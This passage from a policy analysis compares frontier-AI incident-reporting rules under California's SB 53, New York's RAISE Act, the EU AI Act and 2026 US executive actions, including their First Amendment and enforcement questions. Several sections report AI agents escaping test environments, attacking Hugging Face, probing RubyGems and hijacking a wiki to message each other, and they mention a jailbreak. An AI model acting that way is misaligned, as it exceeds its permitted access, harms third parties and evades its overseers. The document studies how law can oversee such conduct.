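|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Other filings with the state | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use, normally every three months | Current details of ownership and business |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports | At least trade secrets, under the state's general records law |
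| Periodic review | From 2027, yearly advice to legislators on definitions and yearly anonymous summaries of incidents | Yearly reports from the new office |
| Agency rulemaking | Limited | Broad |

According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a California incident report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, which a developer could write in an afternoon.

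The confidentiality of these reports has limits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that officials may share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other appropriate state agencies, but must first consider the risk to trade secrets and security. Unlike CIRCIA, SB 53 does not ban using a report to punish the company that filed it. The attorney general no longer receives reports directly but can still obtain them and use them in a lawsuit.

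California's SB 53 has no expiry date, but both California and New York can accept compliance with a suitable federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office will approve such alternatives. Because Illinois also has a frontier law, a company could then file one report instead of three, and no state would have to repeal anything.

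### Computation or developer size

New York's legislators first defined which developers the law covers by the amount and cost of their computation, then added a $500 million revenue test (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The change reflects a disagreement about what makes AI development dangerous.

Supporters of computation thresholds think the danger lies in the model. Training with more computation has generally produced more capable models, and a small company with a very capable model can do as much damage as a large one. But developers can also make a strong model cheaply by distilling another one, and a computation threshold can miss it. The original RAISE Act tried to close this gap by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million. The law would then have applied to much smaller firms, including some that had only built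 on someone else's work.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the case for regulating developers by size in a 2025 essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argued that many risks come from how a company works, including how well it guards its model weights, how it uses unreleased models and what its staff are allowed to say about problems, none of which depends on how many operations went into one training run. They suggested yearly spending on AI research and development as the trigger, perhaps $1 billion, which would exclude universities and startups and would not go out of date with every new training method. The weakness of this trigger is that it could cover a rich company that is building nothing dangerous and miss a poorer one that is.

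SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act combine a compute test with a revenue test. In California, a developer that trains a model with 2×10²⁶ operations and has $80 million in annual revenue must report incidents and publicly describe each new model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. A company with $2 billion in revenue has no duties under SB 53 if it never trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The federal draft would exempt more small firms, because no company with revenue of $50 million or less would count as a frontier developer.

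The combination is sensible for customers of established companies. But a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing has no revenue, so it does not have to send California summaries of the risks from internal use, even though its models are only used internally. Research spending would be a better measure than revenue for deciding who must send those summaries.

SB 53 makes clear that a small firm modifying a downloaded model counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the required amount of computation. A startup that spends $50,000 adapting Larkfield's model would not inherit Larkfield's duties. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that legislation covering smaller developers may be needed later.

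### When a state may compel a company to speak

Both laws require companies to write things they might prefer not to. American courts usually treat compelling speech the same way as banning it, and require the government to show that it had no less restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few rules pass this test, known as strict scrutiny. The states' best hope is an exception that courts first made in a case about advertising.

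In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission. It held that a government may require an advertiser to give "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding such facts. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has since applied the test to rules with purposes other than preventing deception. In 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell buyers about federal guidelines on radiation.

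*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limited the exception. California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice saying that the state offered free or cheap abortions. Five justices found this requirement probably unconstitutional because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject. They also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centers disclose that they had no license. This was a fact about the centers themselves, but California had not shown a real need for the disclosure, and the required wording would have drowned out the centers' own advertisements. A factual disclosure requirement can therefore still fail if it is badly justified or too burdensome. The majority said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

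The closest precedent to SB 53 concerned a 2022 California law that required large social media platforms to send the attorney general twice-yearly reports for publication. Platforms had to state whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other disputed categories, and how they dealt with each. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional. California had defended them as mere transparency, and the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They applied strict scrutiny because a platform that explains what it considers hate speech is giving an opinion on a political question rather than proposing a sale. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce those requirements.

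In these cases, courts have distinguished facts about a company's own products from opinions on contested subjects. The distinction between reporting to an agency and publishing helps the states less than it might seem to. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. Businesses gave these assessments to the state in confidence, but the judges held that the First Amendment still applied because the state was forcing companies to form and write down an opinion. They cited a 2021 Supreme Court decision in favor of Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which later opposed the federal AI mandate. California had demanded the names of charities' major donors for its confidential files, and had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the documents online. The Supreme Court struck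 down the demand because the state collected far more names than it used.

### How SB 53's duties compare

Of SB 53's requirements, the incident report is the least vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. It gives the date of an event, a short account of it and the reasons it meets a statutory definition. Giving those reasons takes some judgment, but the same kind an employer uses in reporting a workplace injury. The report also doesn't reveal donors or members. Because it isn't advertising, *Zauderer* fits it awkwardly, and a state would do better to rely on the long-standing practice of requiring businesses to report accidents to regulators. A ruling that such reports are unconstitutional would cast doubt on much of ordinary safety law.

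Most of the public report on a new model is also safe from charges of overreach, because it covers facts customers want to know about a product, such as the languages the model supports and the uses its developer intends.

The safety framework is easier to attack. Larkfield must explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become catastrophically dangerous, and experts disagree about whether current methods could produce such a model. An opponent would argue that this forces the company to write about a controversial question, as in *X Corp.* The state has three replies. First, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, by number of deaths and dollar damage, whereas the platforms in *X Corp.* had to define hate speech for themselves. Second, the framework describes what the company does with its own product. Third, SB 53 does not prescribe a conclusion, so Larkfield may write that it considers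 the danger remote. This distinguishes it from the compulsory cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2023 because it forced sellers to endorse a claim that most regulators disputed.

The summaries of risks from internal use would be harder to defend than their confidentiality suggests, because the risk assessments in *NetChoice* were also confidential. California could answer that those assessments were really about which lawful material children should see, while an assessment of whether a model might attack a computer network is about conduct.

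SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* sums this up as a duty to "refrain from lying". The state may punish a company for deceiving customers about a product, but it has less room to punish what an executive says about AI risk in a newspaper debate. An exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces the risk of overreach but doesn't remove it.

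If a court struck down the framework or internal-use summary requirements, the incident-reporting requirement could remain in force. Ninth Circuit decisions would not bind the federal courts hearing a challenge to New York's law.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI has already made several of these arguments against another California law, AB 2013. That law, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contained copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in federal court on December 29, 2025. It argued that publishing the summary would destroy the value of its trade secrets, which would be a taking, and that the law compelled speech and was too vague to follow.

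In March 2026 the judge refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. xAI had described its trade secrets too generally to show what it would lose, and the judge saw the law as requiring facts about datasets, not the company's opinions of them. The decision is preliminary and comes from a single trial judge, so it binds nobody else. It still favors SB 53, which requires less information about trade secrets than AB 2013 does and lets companies redact them. But it offers little guidance on the frameworks SB 53 requires, where the argument that the law compels companies to state opinions is strongest.

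xAI has complied with SB 53 itself. It publishes what Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls a "barebones framework" that describes its precautions in cursory terms. A company has little reason to sue over a duty that it can satisfy with a few general pages, so the vagueness that frustrates safety advocates probably also protects the law.

### The executive campaign against state AI laws

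President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. That July, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws. Trump directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that compelled developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. States with such laws could lose part of the money left in a $42 billion federal broadband program. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state ones.

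Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. The order did not invalidate any law, because a president cannot repeal state statutes and must rely on Congress or the courts to override them. It may have affected what other states were willing to pass, but that is hard to measure.

The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on discrimination by automated systems. That law regulates how AI treats people and is more attractive to challenge than a reporting law. The department is not known to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no court is known to have blocked either.

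Besides free speech, the order named two grounds for such suits. The first was conflict with existing federal rules, but few of these cover frontier models. The second was that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state that treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike now has a strong defense.

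The commerce argument is weaker against California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, than against New York. The RAISE Act, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so the state's financial regulator will supervise companies based mostly on the West Coast. Bullock thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep that regulator from being as rigorous as a federal department could be. New York's broad rulemaking power also raises the risk of a lawsuit, since a demanding regulation could provoke one that the modest statute has avoided.

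### The incident that SB 53 missed

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, according to the state's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

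Nobody was hurt, so the attack did not count as a reportable loss of control, and California said it fell short of the threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Wiener told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that Newsom should have accepted the original bill. He has a good case on this point, because SB 1047 covered escapes and failures of controls that increased the risk of critical harm, and an uncontrolled, coordinated cyberattack would probably have met that description. But legislators could have enacted the 72-hour reporting duty without the release ban and audits that made SB 1047 so divisive.

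In August OpenAI became the first major laboratory to request changes to SB 53 when it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's narrow definition of a serious incident, which would cover a model's conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would leave out Larkfield's theft because the attacker is a person and the victim is the developer.

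### Enforcement and what the public can see

California does not have to publish an anonymized summary of incident reports until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports the Office of Emergency Services has received or whether anyone acted on them. New York's law has not yet taken effect, so there is no evidence of how it works in practice.

Because the frameworks are public, outsiders can check whether developers follow them. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's May 2026 framework promised to rate every new model in four risk categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released three models or previews without publishing those ratings. It had assessed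 them under an older internal policy that does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied.

If the accusation is right, OpenAI could face fines of up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company of its size. SB 53 also encourages vagueness. It lets companies choose their own rules and then requires them to follow those rules, so a developer that makes specific promises takes on more legal risk than one that writes as vaguely as xAI. Minimum standards for what a framework must contain would reduce the advantage of being vague, but they would also strengthen the compelled-speech argument.

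Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53, although the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Both claims come from the state's side, and the case has barely begun.

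If the figure of 80 is accurate, it is the best available measure of how much SB 53's definition leaves out. The state learned of those events through an investigation that followed a public scandal, and it is still arguing with the company over the details. Requiring a short statement on each event would have produced less material than a subpoena demands, but sooner and without a dispute over whether the company had to answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, likewise concludes that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

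Newsom had begun to reconsider before the lawsuit. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September he ordered agencies to draw up new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents the resulting recommendations, which go well beyond wider incident reporting. They include state-written safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its successors. The Legislature would have to approve most of these recommendations.

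California went from requiring reports to seeking control over models in less than a year, much as limited-government critics had predicted. But the reports did not prompt that change. The state learned about the most serious incident because OpenAI disclosed it, and the law's failure to cover that incident helped the case for stronger powers. Companies that want to keep a reporting law from growing into a licensing law may therefore benefit from a broader definition of what they must report.

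## Reporting duties under the European Union's AI Act

The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's reporting threshold, but OpenAI reported it to the European Commission, the EU's executive, under the AI Act. The Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments adopted in 2024, binds companies in every member country without further national laws. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. A month earlier, only the EU and China had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

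The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2, 2026. Its first inquiries concern AI agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover those tests.

### Which models the Act covers

The heaviest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is a developer that puts a model on the EU market. The European Commission's examples of systemic risk, quoted by Fortune (2026), include chemical and biological incidents, cyber offense and loss of control. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. That is a tenth of the threshold in California and New York, so the provider of a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations has duties in Europe but not in either state. The Commission says the figure is under review, and can change it unless the Parliament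 or the member governments object.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. The notice can be due early because developers reserve computing power long before they train, as the Act's *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, points out. If Larkfield settled its plans on March 1 for a June training run that would meet the threshold, it would have to notify the Commission by March 15.

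Larkfield could argue, when it sends its notice, that the model's "specific characteristics" make it an exception. It might say, for instance, that most of the computation went into a narrow and harmless skill. The company has the burden of proof, and if it fails to convince the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The Commission can also add a model to that class even if it falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission considers criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. This power lets the Commission catch a distilled model that is dangerous but cheap to train, which a fixed threshold would miss. It also gives officials the kind of discretion that California's legislators removed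 from SB 53.

Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from the systemic-risk duties. A startup that adapts someone else's model does not automatically become a provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### The code and its deadlines

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Providers send these reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate. The passage quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* requires reports "without undue delay" but gives no fixed deadline.

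The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing is voluntary, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under Article 55, a provider that neither signs nor follows a recognized European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

| What a signatory sends the AI Office | Deadline |
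|---|---|
| Safety and security framework | Ready within four weeks of the notice to the Commission, then sent within five business days |
| Report on a new model's risks and safeguards | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report |
| First report of serious, irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
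| First report of a death | 10 days |
| First report of serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Updates on an unresolved incident | At least every four weeks |
| Final report | 60 days after the incident is resolved |

If Larkfield had signed the code, it would have to report its stolen weights within five days, even if nobody had been hurt, whereas California would not require a report until somebody had been hurt. If Larkfield had not signed, its duty would be less certain. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, but it does not mention theft. Larkfield could argue that copying a file does not seriously harm property, since the original is still there.

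The AI Office sees companies' full frameworks and model reports, but the code requires them to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Who may see a report and how the Commission can use it

The Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. *Recital 167* adds national security and the integrity of criminal proceedings to the protected interests. The EU may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they agree to keep it confidential.

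Outsiders can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation, roughly the EU's counterpart to FOIA. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favors disclosure. This protects companies less than CIRCIA's outright exemption does, though an applicant could rarely show such an interest in the details of Larkfield's security.

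The Act has no general limit on using a report against the company that filed it. The Commission published a template for incident reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The Commission has said that filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates the companies, so Larkfield's lawyers would still treat a report as possible evidence.

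Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The law is not a licensing system, because providers need no approval before release, but it gives the Commission far more power than California has under SB 53. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined up to €600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer.

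These powers have procedural limits. The Commission must tell a provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on these safeguards and on the independent experts who would help evaluate models.

### Objections from Washington, Meta and European industry

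The Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are in the EU or "in a third country" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Most of the companies with systemic-risk models are American. Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris in February 2025 that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. That April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code.

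Countries routinely set conditions for foreign goods sold in their markets, and a developer can avoid the Act by keeping its model out of the EU. The American objection is stronger where the duties cover work that a company does in California before deciding where to sell.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights gives his objection some support. Even without signing, Meta still has to report serious incidents under the Act, and it has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

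The same month, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. They complained that unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for European firms to compete. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

A year later, industry got part of what it wanted. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, took effect on July 27, 2026. According to an online guide of the same name, the law delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. It also banned two more practices. The guide found that the law rolled back nothing already in force, which includes the reporting duties. The Commission's consolidated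 text marks every amended passage, and Article 52 has no marks.

According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Legislators relaxed the timetable for rules that affect many European businesses but did not relax the rules that affect a few large developers, most of them foreign. The contrast resembles the one between the Corporate Transparency Act and the chemical declarations, although the high-risk rules also depended on technical standards that were late.

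### Objections from civil society

Other critics thought the code and the Act let companies withhold too much information. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, withdrew from the drafting of the code in March 2025 because it thought the draft neglected the public's access to reliable information. The Future Society, a nonprofit that had taken part in the drafting, objected that the AI Office could receive important information about a model only after its release. A company may indeed deliver its full model report up to three weeks late, as the table above shows.

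Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticized Article 78 for favoring secrecy. It argued that authorities can disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while a company can often block access just by claiming a trade secret. In the Act, "strictly necessary" limits what authorities may request, so Article 78 is less of a bar to publication than this suggests. The point about trade secrets is harder to answer, because an official who disputes a company's claim has to be ready to defend that position in court, and it is easier to leave the document unpublished.

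Companies also make the first decision about whether an event is serious enough to report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes a situation in late November 2026 in which companies still decided how, when and what to report after an AI system escaped.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Legislators wanted to let researchers experiment without first dealing with regulators. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the think tank cep applies this exclusion to the attack on Hugging Face, describing the model as unreleased and the evaluation as internal. It adds that only providers of models already on the market have a duty to report incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points to a second obstacle, the Act's definition of a general-purpose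 model, which leaves out models used only for research before release.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, made a broader version of this argument to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. He called the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a product goes on sale, and said experts had not agreed on how the AI Office could use its powers over a model before release.

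The Commission replied to Soares that the duties to assess and reduce risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Several parts of the Act support this. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training begins. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. A company that builds a model into its own service can normally treat purely internal uses as outside the market, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

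The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". This clause helps the Commission less than it first appears to. An agent that breaks into a real company's servers has reached the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as something a developer plans in order to gather data outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to keep their tests inside a laboratory or simulation.

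Whether the incident was reportable may depend as much on which models were involved as on the law. The Next Web reported that two models attacked Hugging Face and that one was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. However, cep treated the affected model as unreleased. If OpenAI was already selling one of the models in Europe, it would struggle to rely on an exclusion for models not yet on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

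The exclusion is a strong defense when an incident involves only an unreleased model. It is weaker against a charge that a company with other models on sale failed to assess the dangers of its development work. People familiar with the Commission's thinking described such a charge to Bloomberg, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such a charge would also revive the American objection, because the Commission would be judging how a company in San Francisco runs its own experiments.

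### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with the two companies on August 1, 2026, the day before it could begin enforcing the Act. OpenAI had filed a report about Hugging Face, but its record of reporting other incidents is less clear.

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents visited RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and retrieved public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv suggested that OpenAI was interpreting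 "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act's wording makes easy.

Accounts conflict about whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not, but Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He would not say when the report arrived. That date would show whether OpenAI complied, because the incident happened in the spring and the Act requires reports "without undue delay".

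The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The office also wanted to know whether the agents had harmed any organization based in the EU.

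On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not announced a breach or a fine in either case, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the Act covers the tests.

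### What the statute secured

Because legislators wrote these duties into the Act, the Commission has not had to find authority for them in an old law, as President Biden did with the Defense Production Act. Commission officials also cannot revoke them. The duties remained in place despite American pressure and a campaign by some of Europe's largest companies, and the Parliament and the member governments kept them when they reopened the Act in 2026. The Act has no expiry date.

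When the Commission found the companies' voluntary documents inadequate, that legal basis also let it send requests that carry fines for refusal or deception. California's attorney general has had to seek similar information through subpoenas and a lawsuit.

Enforcement still depends on the people in charge. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but that the Commission must give it political backing, money and technical experts. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute wrote that information requests "are not enough to enforce the AI Act".

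The statute also left its most important terms open. It does not say how serious an incident must be or whether the duty covers a model that a company is still testing, and a voluntary code cannot settle either question for a company that disputes the code's answer. If the Commission imposes a fine, judges may have to decide both. Article 55 could have required providers to report any unauthorized access to an outside computer system, including during development. That requirement would have covered the attacks on Hugging Face and on the companies that Anthropic's models entered, and it would have told American developers in advance which events in their own laboratories they had to report to the EU.

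## The White House's 2026 model reviews and export controls

The EU and California put their reporting duties in published statutes, but in 2026 the White House set up oversight of many of the same companies without a statute. An executive order of June 2 invited developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. The department dropped the requirement after 18 days, and the one known lawsuit against it ended without a ruling.

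| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal instrument | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 21 | Trump pulls a draft order on model reviews | None | He signed a milder version on June 2 |
| June 2 | Voluntary reviews before release | Executive Order 14409 | Agencies wrote a framework by early August |
| June 12 | Licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Letter under export-control law | Commerce eased it on June 26 and lifted it on June 30 |
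| June 26 | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 | None known; a government request | Broad launch on July 9 |
| August 4 | Officials brief selected companies on the framework | Unpublished document under the June order | Still unpublished in mid-October |
| September 29 | Agencies must say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" | Executive order | No duties for developers |
| September 29 | Companies promise controls and audits | Voluntary accord | A further joint commitment by mid-October |

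### The draft of May and the order of June

The draft executive order that Trump pulled in May gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The news outlet NOTUS reported that David Sacks, the president's former AI czar, had raised concerns about the effect on the industry. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (The Washington Times, 2026). The order he signed two weeks later allowed 30 days.

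*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order in the Federal Register, cites no statute as its authority. It mostly instructs federal officials, which a president can do without a statute. President Biden needed the Defense Production Act for his 2023 order because it imposed a duty on companies.

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the reviews. The National Security Agency (NSA) leads classified tests of what models can do in cyberattacks, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether an unfinished model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. Because the benchmark is secret, a company like Larkfield has to ask whether a model is covered, rather than working it out for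 itself as it could with a limit of 10²⁶ operations.

The order requires agencies to protect the information developers share under "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, use and disclosure, but it leaves the wording of those rules to the agencies. Only Congress can create a new exemption from FOIA, so developers depend on existing exemptions and any agreements they sign. The order has no expiry date, and any president can revoke it.

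The order's ban on licensing is narrow. Section 3(c) states that "nothing in this section" authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. That only prevents officials from citing the review program as their authority for a licence. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and gives companies no right to enforce the order in court.

On the day of the signing, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that classified benchmarks and federal determinations could become "a de facto gatekeeping regime" (ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)).

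### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12, shortly after the company released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He ordered it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter cited legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

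The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised the problem with the administration. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow technique, asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws this revealed were minor and already public. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (The Next Web, 2026) gives this account and adds that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, also lost access. The government is not known to have published an assessment that would let outsiders judge who was right.

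Earlier reporting might have helped here. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) notes that the revoked 2023 mandate had required companies to share test results on this kind of weakness.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign staff, but left Fable 5 blocked. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A third letter, dated June 30, ended the licence requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

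### How a letter can bind one company

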